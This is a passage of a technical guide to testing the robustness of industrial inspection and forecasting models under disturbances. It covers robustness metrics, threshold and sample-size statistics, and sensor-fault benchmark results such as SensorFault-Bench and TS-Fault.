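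The difference matters when people claim progress. Between AlexNet and the much later ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative measure hardly improved and may have got slightly worse. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mostly because it made fewer errors on all pictures.

### Flips and moving estimates

A tester can calculate a flip rate on thousands of unlabelled pictures from the archive. Hendrycks and Dietterich used sequences in which each picture differs slightly from the one before, for instance by one more step of brightness. For *m* sequences of *n* pictures each,

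flip probability = (number of neighbouring pairs with different decisions) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" divides the share of predictions that change under small perturbations by AlexNet's share and calls the result the flip rate. A plant can skip the division and use its model's share directly.

The number of flips depends on which pictures the tester compares. Suppose a housing gets the verdicts reject, accept, accept, accept, accept as the lamp dims. Comparing neighbouring pictures gives one flip in four comparisons, but comparing each picture with the original gives four. If the verdicts alternate between reject and accept, comparing neighbours gives four flips and comparing with the original gives two. Comparing neighbours reveals erratic behaviour, while comparing with the original shows how many verdicts differ from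 the original one. With random noise, only the comparison with the original makes sense, because noisy copies have no natural order.

Where labels exist, the tester should count flips that introduce errors separately from flips that correct them, because a single rate would combine the aged lamp's 12 new escapes with its five corrected false rejects.

For a soft sensor, the equivalent of a flip is a movement in the estimate. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, but their measure suits any model that returns a number. The tester perturbs each case *K* times and takes the root mean square of the changes:

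volatility of a case = √( Σ (perturbed estimate − original estimate)² / *K* ).

The model's score is the root mean square change in the estimate for each case, averaged over all cases, and has the same unit as the estimate. Using the largest change in each case instead gives a worst-case score. If five perturbations move a moisture estimate by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points, the root mean square change is 0.46 and the largest change is 1.0.

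The tester could also measure how far the perturbed estimates are from the true value. Suppose the laboratory finds 12.4% moisture, the soft sensor's original estimate is 12.0%, and a perturbation moves it to 12.4%. The estimate has changed by 0.4 percentage points, while its error has fallen from 0.4 points to zero. Prakash R and colleagues prefer the change as a measure of stability, because the error combines instability with any bias the model already had. A plant needs to know the error as well, because its product depends on it.

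They also consider their score more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone, because it has no upper limit. This objection is weaker in a factory, where someone who has to dry powder to within 0.5 points of a target can reasonably demand that realistic disturbances move the estimate by no more than, say, 0.2 points. A very low score doesn't prove that a model is good, though, since a soft sensor that returned 12% for every batch would score zero.

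### Worst cases and smallest changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish a model's average performance under the disturbances it is likely to meet from its performance under the most harmful small change anyone could construct for it. The lowest cell in a plant's grid is the worst result among the settings someone chose to test, so it measures neither. Finding worse results takes a deliberate search.

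A stricter worst-case metric counts the parts that the model gets right under every setting. In the earlier test of combined disturbances, the scratch station caught 46 of 50 scratched parts in dim light and 45 with blur. If it also missed, in both tests, the two scratches that it misses in perfect conditions, it catches between 43 and 45 parts every time, depending on how many of the same scratches dimming and blur hide. This count can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds settings, so it is comparable between models only if they are tested under the same settings.

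To find the smallest decision-changing perturbation, the tester raises the severity until a given part's verdict changes, rather than fixing the severity and counting failures. Suppose a scratched housing's score falls by 0.005 for every 1% of light lost. With the rejection threshold at 0.50, a housing that scored 0.55 is wrongly accepted once the lamp has lost more than 10% of its light, while one that scored 0.90 stays rejected until the loss exceeds 80%. A list of these values shows which parts will fail first.

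The smallest perturbation that flips a model's verdict is easy to find along a single scale such as brightness. When every pixel may change independently, finding the true minimum is usually impractical, so researchers estimate a lower bound. If the score can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input, a perturbation smaller than margin/*L* cannot flip the verdict. But *L* normally has to be estimated from samples, and if the estimate is too low, the bound overstates the model's robustness. ISO's draft standard on statistical methods therefore recommends using this kind of estimate only to compare models, not to judge one in absolute terms.

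### One score for many disturbances

Managers often ask for a single number. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, propose one for models that forecast industrial sensor data. It has three steps. For each test sample and each severity they calculate

relative performance = (clean error + *ε*) / (disturbed error + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They integrate this over severity from 0 to 1 and average over the samples, which gives a score for one disturbance. The overall score is the product of the scores for all disturbances.

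Suppose a forecast has an error of 1 on clean data, and drift raises it to 1.25, 2, 4 and 5 at severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The relative performances, starting with clean data, are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, and the score for drift is 0.54. A score of 1 means that drift did no harm, and the score can exceed 1 if a disturbance improves the forecasts.

Two details of the formula affect the result considerably. Windmann and colleagues use squared errors, so a forecast whose errors double gets a relative performance of 0.25, whereas with absolute errors it would get 0.5. They also take the ratio for each sample before averaging, so samples that the model happened to forecast almost perfectly strongly influence the score. If two samples have clean errors of 0.01 and 1.00 and disturbed errors of 0.11 and 1.10, their ratios are 0.09 and 0.91, which average 0.50. Dividing the total clean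 error by the total disturbed error gives 0.83. Anyone who recalculates a published score needs to know which type of error and which averaging method the publisher used.

Windmann and colleagues chose the product because a complete failure under one disturbance then drags the whole score down. A mean would dilute such a failure, they argue, and a minimum would ignore moderate losses elsewhere. Some invented cases with ten disturbances show what each choice costs:

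| Scores for ten disturbances | Product | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 1.0 and one at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1.0 and one at 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A model with ten mild weaknesses has the same mean as one that fails totally under one disturbance, which supports their argument. But the product cannot distinguish ten mild weaknesses from one severe one, although a plant might tolerate the mild ones and fix the severe one with a better sensor.

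The product also shrinks as the list of disturbances grows. A model that scores 0.9 under every disturbance gets 0.59 on a list of five and 0.35 on a list of ten. Splitting "noise" into "high-frequency noise" and "low-frequency noise" can therefore lower the product without any change in the model. Taking the *n*th root of a product of *n* scores removes this dependence on length, but it doesn't prevent a score of 1.25 under one disturbance from cancelling a score of 0.8 under another.

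Multiplying scores is easier to justify when they are probabilities. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) defines robustness as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given setting. If three perturbations act independently and leave 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs correctly classified, all three together should leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Ratios of errors are not probabilities, so the product of 0.35 in the table above is not a probability either.

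Arif and colleagues also show how to check the assumption of independence. For the scratch station, the detection rates were 92% in dim light and 90% with blur, so independence predicts 82.8% with both, or about 41 of 50 parts. The station caught 30. The standardised difference is

(0.600 − 0.828) / √(0.828 × 0.172 / 50) = −4.3,

and its square, 18, is far above the value of 3.8 that chance would exceed only one time in twenty. The check is approximate, because the prediction comes from the same 50 parts, but the conclusion is safe. Multiplying the separate results would make the station look much better than it is.

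A plain average over all combinations of perturbations implicitly gives some conditions more weight than others. With three perturbations at six levels each, including zero, there are 216 settings, and all three perturbations are active in 125 of them. Those settings therefore get 58% of the weight, although they may be the rarest conditions in the plant.

It is safer not to combine the scores when approving a model. Under ISO's draft, each part of the domain should meet its own threshold. A single score is more useful for ranking a long list of candidates before anyone looks at the details.

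### A good ratio from a bad model

A model that performs badly everywhere can still score high on any metric that divides disturbed performance by clean performance, or clean error by disturbed error. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) uses such a ratio and gives the extreme case of an untrained model that answers at random, which is as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones and so has a ratio of 1. The paper therefore compares ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy.

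Realistic models can show the same effect. Suppose a disturbance raises one soft sensor's error from 10 to 11 and another's from 1 to 5. The ratios of undisturbed to disturbed error are 0.91 and 0.20, although the second soft sensor is still more than twice as accurate under the disturbance. Windmann and colleagues warn that their relative performance metric measures only the effect of disturbances, and in their benchmark the model with the lowest forecasting error had the lowest robustness score. Performance drops have the same weakness. Under ISO's draft, a system counts as robust if its drop is smaller than the threshold, and the earlier model that fell from 70% to 69% in dim light would meet almost any such threshold. A pass mark for the drop or the ratio should always be combined with a minimum for performance under the disturbance.

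### How AUROC can miss a shift in all scores

Studies of defect detection often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Researchers can conveniently calculate it without choosing a threshold, but relying on it is dangerous for a plant, which has to accept or reject parts at a specific threshold.

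Suppose the scores of good parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of defective parts follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. The station rejects parts that score above 2.33. A new lamp or a dirty lens then moves every score by the same amount:

| Shift in all scores | False rejects | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
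| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged, because each defective part still outscores the same good parts. On a line that makes 10,000 good parts a day, the upward shift raises daily false rejects from 100 to about 920. The downward shift reduces false rejects but raises the share of missed defects to 63%, so someone who counts only false rejects would mistake it for an improvement.

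In real detectors, AUROC is only loosely connected to the detection rate at a given threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested several detectors on pictures of real production defects. One had an average AUROC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of small point defects at its threshold. The AUROC also covered other kinds of defect, which may account for part of the gap. When Deng repeated the test with three different splits of the defect-free pictures, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

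A related mistake is to use the test labels to choose the threshold. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) describes a detector that reached an accuracy of 0.98 on a standard benchmark when its threshold came from the labelled test data. When the researchers set the threshold from training images of good parts alone, as a plant with few known defects would have to, accuracy fell to 0.79 because the detector rejected too many good parts. In a perturbation test, the equivalent error is to readjust the threshold at every severity. Moving it from 2.33 to 3.33 after the upward shift would restore the 1% rate of false rejects, and the test would show no harm. If the station won't readjust its threshold in production, the tester should keep it fixed during the test.

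The AUROC is still useful for diagnosis. If the error rates get worse but the AUROC does not change, the scores of good and defective parts are as separable as before, and a new threshold may solve the problem. If the AUROC falls too, the scores overlap more, and moving the threshold mostly trades escapes for false rejects.

### Deriving the pass mark

A pass mark should be based on what the plant can tolerate. Suppose 500 in every million housings are scratched, and the customer accepts at most 50 scratched housings per million. The station can then miss one scratched housing in ten, so it needs a detection rate of at least 90%, or 45 of every 50 scratched housings. It also needs a limit on false rejects, because a station that rejected every housing would catch every scratch. If these marks apply at every severity from 0 to 1, the model must also meet them at the edge of the realistic range.

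ISO's draft lists three values that the tester may compare with a threshold: the measured drop in performance, the share of cases that fail a pass/fail test and, for rare failures, the estimated probability that the model violates the required property. The value must be below the threshold, which should suit the task, the domain and existing good practice. If nobody can set a threshold when the project starts, the developers must set one during design, after measuring a baseline.

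The drop must be lower than the threshold, so a drop equal to it fails. For example, a fall from 48 catches to 46 in 50 is exactly four points and fails a four-point threshold. More importantly, the rule compares the measured value with the threshold without allowing for the size of the test. It treats a model that fails one case in 20 the same as one that fails 100 in 2,000, although the evidence about the second is much stronger.

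### How many parts the test needs

Catching 45 of 50 scratched parts does not establish a detection rate of 90%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p* in *n* trials runs between

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 in 50 it runs from 79% to 96%. The true detection rate could easily be 82%, in which case the customer would receive almost twice as many scratched housings as agreed.

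If a test of *n* parts produces no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. When the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A test of 300 parts without a failure therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, but not that it is at most 0.1%.

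The exact version of the same calculation appears in Deng's plan for setting a threshold from good parts. If an engineer puts the threshold at the highest score among the good parts in a sample, the sample needs at least this many parts to support a given limit on false rejects with 95% confidence:

| Highest rate of false rejects | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
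| Good parts needed | 29 | 59 | 149 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

With 150 good parts, the confidence for a limit of 1% is only 78%. Even a correct calculation leaves some risk. Deng set thresholds meant to keep false rejects below 10%, but in one of six runs on pictures of magnetic tiles, the false-reject rate on new good pictures was 12.3%.

Drug researchers use the 3/*n* rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that detecting no events does not prove a treatment harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Likewise, in a factory, if the inspector who labelled the test parts overlooks faint scratches, the test will record no failures on the scratched parts, whatever the station does.

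A test that allows zero failures needs the fewest samples to demonstrate a claim, but good models often fail it. The table shows test plans for demonstrating a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the chance that a model with a true rate of 96% passes each one.

| Misses allowed | Scratched parts needed | Chance that a 96% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 31% |
| 1 | 46 | 45% |
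| 2 | 61 | 56% |
| 5 | 103 | 77% |

To prove a 90% detection rate with 50 parts, the scratch station can miss only one. It caught 48 in the clean test, with the lamp undimmed, so that test does not prove the rate.

### Perturbed copies are not new parts

Perturbed pictures of the same scratch are not independent trials, because a model that finds a deep scratch in one picture will probably find it in most of the others. Suppose software applies 150 perturbations to a picture of each of 20 scratched housings, and the model catches the scratch in all 3,000 resulting pictures. The 3/*n* rule would limit the miss rate to 0.1% if those pictures were independent. Since the test contains only 20 scratches, the exact limit is 14%, based on 20 successes in 20 trials.

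How much the copies add depends on how alike their results are. For *k* copies of each part, a standard formula in survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

total pictures / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same part. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are worth about 40 independent trials, and with *ρ* = 0.1 about 190. A test without failures provides no estimate of *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to count parts. Extra copies are still worth making, because they reveal at which severity each of the 20 scratches disappears. They just can't show how the model will treat a 21st scratch.

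The independent unit may be larger than a part. If one worn tool scratched ten housings in the same place, they are closer to one case than to ten. Deng recommends analysing pictures that share a batch, a tool state or a specimen at the level of that shared unit, and applied the same principle to 1,080 evaluations of 120 defect pictures by using a bootstrap. This method draws pictures at random with replacement, keeps all the evaluations of each drawn picture together, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results form the interval. If the test had no failures, the bootstrap is useless, because every redrawn sample has no failures either and the interval's width shrinks to zero.

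If approval requires a model to pass at 95% confidence under each of ten disturbances, a model that is truly inadequate under one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. The other nine tests do not increase the risk of approving it, but they do make a good model more likely to be rejected. A model with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only 60% of the time if the results were independent. Relaxing the pass mark afterwards would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance, so a plant that wants to approve good models more reliably has to collect more defective parts before testing starts.

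## Testing models that read sensor and process data

A soft sensor or a forecasting model receives a window of recent readings from several sensors. To test it, an engineer replaces some of those readings with what a faulty sensor would have recorded and compares the model's errors before and after. Much of the recent evidence comes from forecasting, where the next readings in the data already provide the correct answers.

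### Ten sensor faults

Windmann and colleagues simulated ten sensor faults in their 2025 benchmark. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, which keeps the eight faults that can affect continuous signals and gives exact formulas and limits for them.

Both benchmarks apply the faults to standardised data. To standardise a reading, the tester subtracts the sensor's mean in the training data and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above that mean. The table shows what each fault does to six standardised readings: 0.0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. For the last two faults, the table uses a valve signal of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 instead.

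| Fault | Operation | Readings afterwards | Strongest setting in SensorFault-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant, here 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.5, 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Fading amplitude | Multiplies by a factor below 1, here 0.5 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Noise | Adds a random number to each reading, here with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 1.1, 1.2, 0.7, 0.7 | Standard deviation 1 |
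| Flat sensor | Repeats the last good reading, here for three steps | 0.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | All readings after the first |
| Missing data | Removes a stretch of readings | 0.0, 0.4, –, –, –, 0.6 | Half the window, on all sensors |
| Faster sampling | Runs through the signal too fast, here at double speed, then repeats the last value | 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Ten times too fast |
| Slower sampling | Runs through the signal too slowly, here at half speed | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | Five times too slow |
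| Outlier | Adds a large value to one reading, here 5 | 0.0, 0.4, 5.8, 1.2, 1.0, 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Wrong discrete value | Sets the signal to a state that does not exist | 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 0 | Not included |
| Oscillating discrete value | Switches between two valid states | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Not included |

A constant offset is a realistic imitation of drift over a short window. A thermocouple that drifts by 2 °C a year moves by only 0.02 °C in four days. SensorFault-Bench fills gaps with the last valid reading, as many live systems do, so during a gap the model receives flat readings from several sensors at once. A plant's data system could mark the gap for the model, but a stuck sensor keeps sending plausible values that nothing marks as wrong.

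Standardised units make datasets comparable, but fault sizes set in these units can be far from realistic for a particular plant. Suppose a controller holds a dryer's inlet air at 180 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench is then about 0.4 °C, while a 2 °C thermocouple drift is four standard deviations. Windmann and colleagues made the limits adjustable, so plant operators can set their own.

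Simulating fading on standardised data causes a similar problem. Multiplying a standardised reading by 0.25 shrinks its distance from the mean, so a sensor with a mean of 180 °C that should read 188 °C reads 182 °C, whereas an amplifier that had lost three quarters of its gain would make it read 47 °C. It is safer to simulate the fault on the raw readings and standardise them afterwards.

Replaying recorded data also can't reproduce what happens when a controller acts on the faulty sensor. If the dryer's control thermocouple reads 2 °C too high, the controller cools the air until the reading returns to 180 °C. The recorded temperature then looks normal, but the air is at 178 °C and the powder comes out wetter. SensorFault-Bench excludes such cases because they require a simulation of the process.

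### A test run from raw data to severity curve

```
split the record by time into training, validation and test data
standardise all three with the training means and standard deviations
train the model, choose its settings on the validation data, freeze it
windows = random sample of (history, future) pairs from the test data
clean = mean of error(model(history), future) over windows

for each fault:
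    for severity in 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0:
        for each (history, future) in windows:
            sensors = random choice of sensors to disturb
            disturbed = history with the fault applied to those sensors
            store error(model(disturbed), future)
        curve[fault, severity] = mean of the stored errors
```

The future readings stay undisturbed because operators want to know how hot the oil will be, not what a broken thermometer will display. The tester must standardise the windows with the means and standard deviations of the training data, because standardising each disturbed window with its own mean would remove a constant drift before the data reached the model. The clean and disturbed runs use the same windows, so their results form matched pairs.

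SensorFault-Bench draws a random severity for each of 10,000 windows instead of stepping through the severities. This gives an average over the whole scale, but plant operators also need to see how performance changes with severity and where the model stops being good enough. The number of disturbed sensors also rises with severity. With 20 continuous sensors, a fault affects one sensor at the lowest severities, five at severity 0.5 and ten at severity 1. Operators can learn more by varying severity and the number of sensors separately, and by disturbing one sensor at a time to find which sensors the model depends on most.

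### Nine architectures and six datasets

For the 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using many settings for each of nine architectures, and kept the best model for each architecture and dataset. The six datasets cover electricity consumption, transformer temperatures and loads (at two sampling rates), a water circulation test rig, a scaled-down water treatment plant and a German water supply. Each model forecast the next 30 time steps from the previous 90, with faults in 10% of the sensors.

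The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the six datasets. The error is the mean squared error in standardised units. The robustness score is the product of the results for the individual faults, and a score of 1 means that the faults did no harm.

| Model | Type | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Weighted sums of past readings, with the trend handled separately | 0.259 ± 0.181 | 0.275 ± 0.246 |
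| Informer | Attention, which weighs time steps against one another | 0.355 ± 0.201 | 0.475 ± 0.267 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.358 ± 0.212 | 0.475 ± 0.258 |
| RIMs | Recurrent, with several independent modules | 0.387 ± 0.225 | 0.589 ± 0.286 |
| MLP | Fully connected layers | 0.392 ± 0.246 | 0.458 ± 0.249 |
| TCN | Filters that slide along the time axis | 0.436 ± 0.283 | 0.450 ± 0.281 |
| GRU | Recurrent, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 0.462 ± 0.321 | 0.595 ± 0.354 |
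| LSTM | Recurrent, reading step by step with a memory | 0.502 ± 0.368 | 0.641 ± 0.341 |
| Mamba | State-space model | 0.718 ± 0.730 | 0.519 ± 0.380 |

DLinear had the lowest error and the lowest robustness score, while the LSTM had the highest robustness score and the second-highest error. Windmann and colleagues conclude that simpler linear models are often more accurate but less robust, and that recurrent models are more robust and moderately accurate.

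The trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not hold for every pair of models. RIMs are both more accurate and more robust than the MLP and the TCN. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.58, and a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in ten. Windmann and colleagues also write that Mamba did poorly on both measures, but its robustness score is the fourth highest.

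The spread across datasets is as large as most of the differences between models. The LSTM leads the GRU by 0.05, while each model's score varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The LSTM's gap with DLinear is larger, at 0.37, which would be about twice its standard error if the two sets of scores were independent. But the models were tested on the same datasets, so the gap should be compared with how much it varies from dataset to dataset, which can't be calculated from the averages. Two of the six datasets also come from the same transformer data, so the six aren't all independent. None comes from a production line, so the ranking may not hold for a plant's own models.

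Missing data did the most harm overall, and the recurrent models and Mamba withstood it better than the others. Missing data also shifted the period the models had to forecast, so its score is partly a comparison between two different tasks. On the water treatment data, outliers and oscillating discrete values notably worsened DLinear's performance, while faster and slower sampling did no harm.

### Is the linear model the worse choice?

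The robustness score compares a model only with itself, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a large error. If ten faults contributed equally to the product that gives DLinear's low score, the typical score for one fault would be the tenth root of that product. Dividing DLinear's clean error by this root gives its approximate error under one fault, which shows roughly how much the low score matters.

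| | DLinear | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.259 | 0.502 |
| Robustness score | 0.275 | 0.641 |
| Tenth root | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Estimated error under a typical fault | 0.29 | 0.52 |

This illustration is not a measured result, but it suggests that DLinear with a typical fault still makes a much smaller error than an LSTM with perfect sensors. If a single fault causes all the damage, however, DLinear's error under that fault would be 0.259/0.275 = 0.94, which is larger than the LSTM's 0.502/0.641 = 0.78.

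The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, because the score averages ratios rather than errors. An average ratio of 0.88 could mean that the error grows slightly in every window. It could also mean that the error is unchanged in 88 windows out of 100 and grows a hundredfold in the other 12, which would make the average error about 13 times as large as the clean one.

The 2025 results give another reason to doubt that DLinear is fragile. The test data come from a later period than the validation data, so they also reflect any real changes between the two periods. DLinear's error rose from 0.217 to 0.259, or 19%, while the LSTM's rose from 0.258 to 0.502, or 95%. Part of the rise may only reflect that the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the validation data. Still, DLinear's performance declined least on the later data, even though it had the worst score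 for simulated faults. The LSTM's large error on test data without simulated faults also makes its robustness score look better, because a fault that adds a fixed amount of error makes a smaller proportional difference when the model is already inaccurate.

SensorFault-Bench allows a better comparison because it reports absolute errors. It includes the GRU, which is closely related to the LSTM, but not the LSTM itself. In the table, a model's worst fault is the one with the highest error averaged over all severities.

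| Forecast | DLinear, clean | DLinear, worst fault | GRU, clean | GRU, worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing, 6 hours | 0.329 | 0.536 | 0.281 | 0.352 |
| Wind turbine power, 6 hours | 0.340 | 0.428 | 0.346 | 0.368 |
| All 7 transformer sensors, 96 hours | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.664 | 0.707 |
| All 862 road sensors, 96 hours | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.932 |

When each model faces its own worst fault, DLinear performs better in two cases and the GRU in the other two. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds, and the better model under faults in each case stayed the same. In the wind turbine case, the two models perform almost equally well on clean data, so an ordinary test gives no reason to prefer either, but the GRU's error under its worst fault is 14% lower.

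An extra experiment on the transformer data shows that the ratio can mislead. When the models forecast only the oil temperature, six hours ahead, the worst fault raised DLinear's error from 0.018 to 0.112 (6.2-fold) and the GRU's from 0.022 to 0.122 (5.6-fold). By this ratio, the GRU is more robust, although DLinear was more accurate with and without the fault.

In the same experiment, the most harmful faults depended on what the models had to forecast. Stuck sensors or missing data did the most harm to every model in a 96-hour forecast of all seven sensors, but noise or fading did the most harm when the oil temperature was the only target. A plant that needs forecasts of a single quantity therefore can't rely on a fault ranking from a benchmark where models forecast every sensor.

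### When the faults become extreme

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models with four kinds of fault, placed in the parts of the window that mattered most for the forecast. Two were local: a brief event with distorted timing, and a broken relationship between sensors that normally move together. The other two were much more severe: a change of operating regime with gaps in the data, and a sensor fault that spreads to the sensors downstream. The table gives the median increase in error for each kind of fault.

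| | DLinear | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.562 | 0.733 |
| Brief event with distorted timing | +7% | 0% |
| Broken relationship between sensors | +1% | 0% |
| Regime change with gaps | +25,400% | +9% |
| Spreading sensor fault | +1,800% | +8% |

DLinear remains more accurate than the LSTM under the local faults but is useless under the severe ones, which hardly affect the LSTM. The models' structures plausibly explain this difference. DLinear's forecast is a weighted sum of the readings, so doubling the disturbance of a reading doubles its effect on the forecast and quadruples its contribution to the squared error. An LSTM passes its internal signals through functions that level off, so even an extreme reading can change the forecast by only a limited amount.

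Suppose a linear model has a squared error of 0.26 without drift, while a recurrent model's error stays near 0.50 with or without it. A drift of one standard deviation adds 0.04 to the linear model's error. A drift of 2.5 standard deviations adds 0.25, which makes the two models about equal, and a drift of ten adds 4. Which model is better therefore depends on the strongest fault that is realistic for the plant, and on whether anything stops worse readings from reaching the model.

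The severe faults in *TS-Fault* are probably beyond that point for most plants. The benchmark includes a naive forecaster that repeats the last reading. Its mean squared error across all faults was 129.5, which has a square root of 11.4. If the errors are in standardised units, as the results on clean data suggest, the last readings must often have been more than ten standard deviations from normal. A simple range check would reject many of these readings before they reached the model.

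To simulate a regime change, Zhao and colleagues rewrite the input but score the forecast against the original future, in which no change took place. This is a fair test if the change exists only in the data. If the plant really had changed its operating point, this scoring would penalize a model for correctly following the new readings.

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness, and conclude that choosing a forecaster by its clean error favours fragile models. But they measured robustness as the relative increase in error, which favours inaccurate models, as the 2025 score does. Their comparison of model rankings on clean and faulty data for each kind of fault is more informative. The correlation between the rankings was above 0.92 for the local faults and close to zero for the severe ones, so clean accuracy predicts performance well under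 local faults but hardly at all under severe ones.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Several groups have trained large models on time series from many fields, which users can apply to new data without further training. This is attractive for a plant with little historical data, but the results under sensor faults are poor so far. In *TS-Fault*, three such models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the highest average errors under faults of all 21 models, between 153 and 166, and did worse than the naive forecaster. But under the local faults, their errors rose by no more than 8%.

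The newer Chronos-2 had similar results on the milder SensorFault-Bench. Even without faults, it was only about as accurate as repeating the last reading on the air pollution data, and slightly less accurate on the wind turbine data. On the transformer and road data it forecast reasonably well with clean inputs, but faults increased its errors more than any other model's, by 45% and 91%. Stuck sensors caused the largest increases. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model with no training on the plant's data has to guess from context whether a flat line is a failed sensor or a steady process, but they didn't test this explanation. Both benchmarks used the pretrained models without further training, so the results don't apply to a version that a plant has trained further on its own records.

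### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

An architecture's average can hide large differences between individual models. PatchTST, an attention model, had a clean error between 0.330 and 0.338 on the Beijing data with each of three training seeds. Under its worst fault, its error grew by factors of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 for the three seeds.

Windmann and colleagues then compared the 14 PatchTST versions whose validation errors were within 3% of the best. Four of them, all larger networks with a high learning rate, were especially vulnerable to outliers, and their errors grew by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.3 for the other ten. An engineer could not have identified these four from the clean results, so the plant has to test the exact model it intends to install. When several versions are practically tied on clean data, the engineer can also improve robustness with little extra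 effort by running the fault test on all of them, using validation data, and keeping the one that performs best.

Training methods can help too, although none of the seven that Windmann and colleagues tried worked in every case. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small input change that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the changed input. On the Beijing data, this cut DLinear's error under its worst fault from 0.536 to 0.425 without reducing its accuracy on clean data. The GRU's error was still lower, at 0.352. On the road data, adversarial training made the models' errors grow slightly more under faults on average.

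They also trained models on seven simulated faults that were similar but not identical to the test faults, such as a drift that grows during the window instead of a constant one. A model trained on the test faults themselves might learn to recognise only those. This method reduced the growth in error consistently on the road data but not elsewhere.

Reversible instance normalisation, a popular technique, subtracts each window's own mean before the forecast and adds it back afterwards. If a sensor reads 0.5 too high and the model has to forecast that same sensor, the forecast includes the full offset. On average, the technique increased the error under the worst fault on all four datasets and with every seed, although it reduced the clean error on two of the datasets.

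### Readings that arrive late or not at all

In an earlier study, *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) looked at classifiers, which assign a whole series of readings to a category. Some network protocols don't guarantee that messages between sensor and controller arrive in order, or at all, so they simulated both faults. They swapped between 1% and 20% of the readings with others up to ten positions away, or deleted the same share and replaced each missing reading with the average of its neighbours.

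One study trained seven kinds of classifier on 20 public sensor datasets and tested the 53 models that were more than 90% accurate by deleting or swapping readings. Deleting readings did little harm, because the average of two neighbours is usually close to the lost value. The one large exception was a model that lost between 21 and 41 percentage points on one dataset. Swapping readings did much more damage. In the worst setting, the convolutional networks ResNet and FCN lost about 30 points on average, while the MLP, a simpler network, lost about three. A range check can't detect this fault, because swapping changes only the order of the values.

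The comparison between models was uneven, however, because the MLP had passed the 90% mark on only four datasets and ResNet on 13. The MLP's average may therefore come from easier data. Benedick and colleagues then collected their own data from a model factory in which a light sensor sorts parts by colour. On this data the ranking reversed, with the MLP losing up to about 12 points and ResNet about one.

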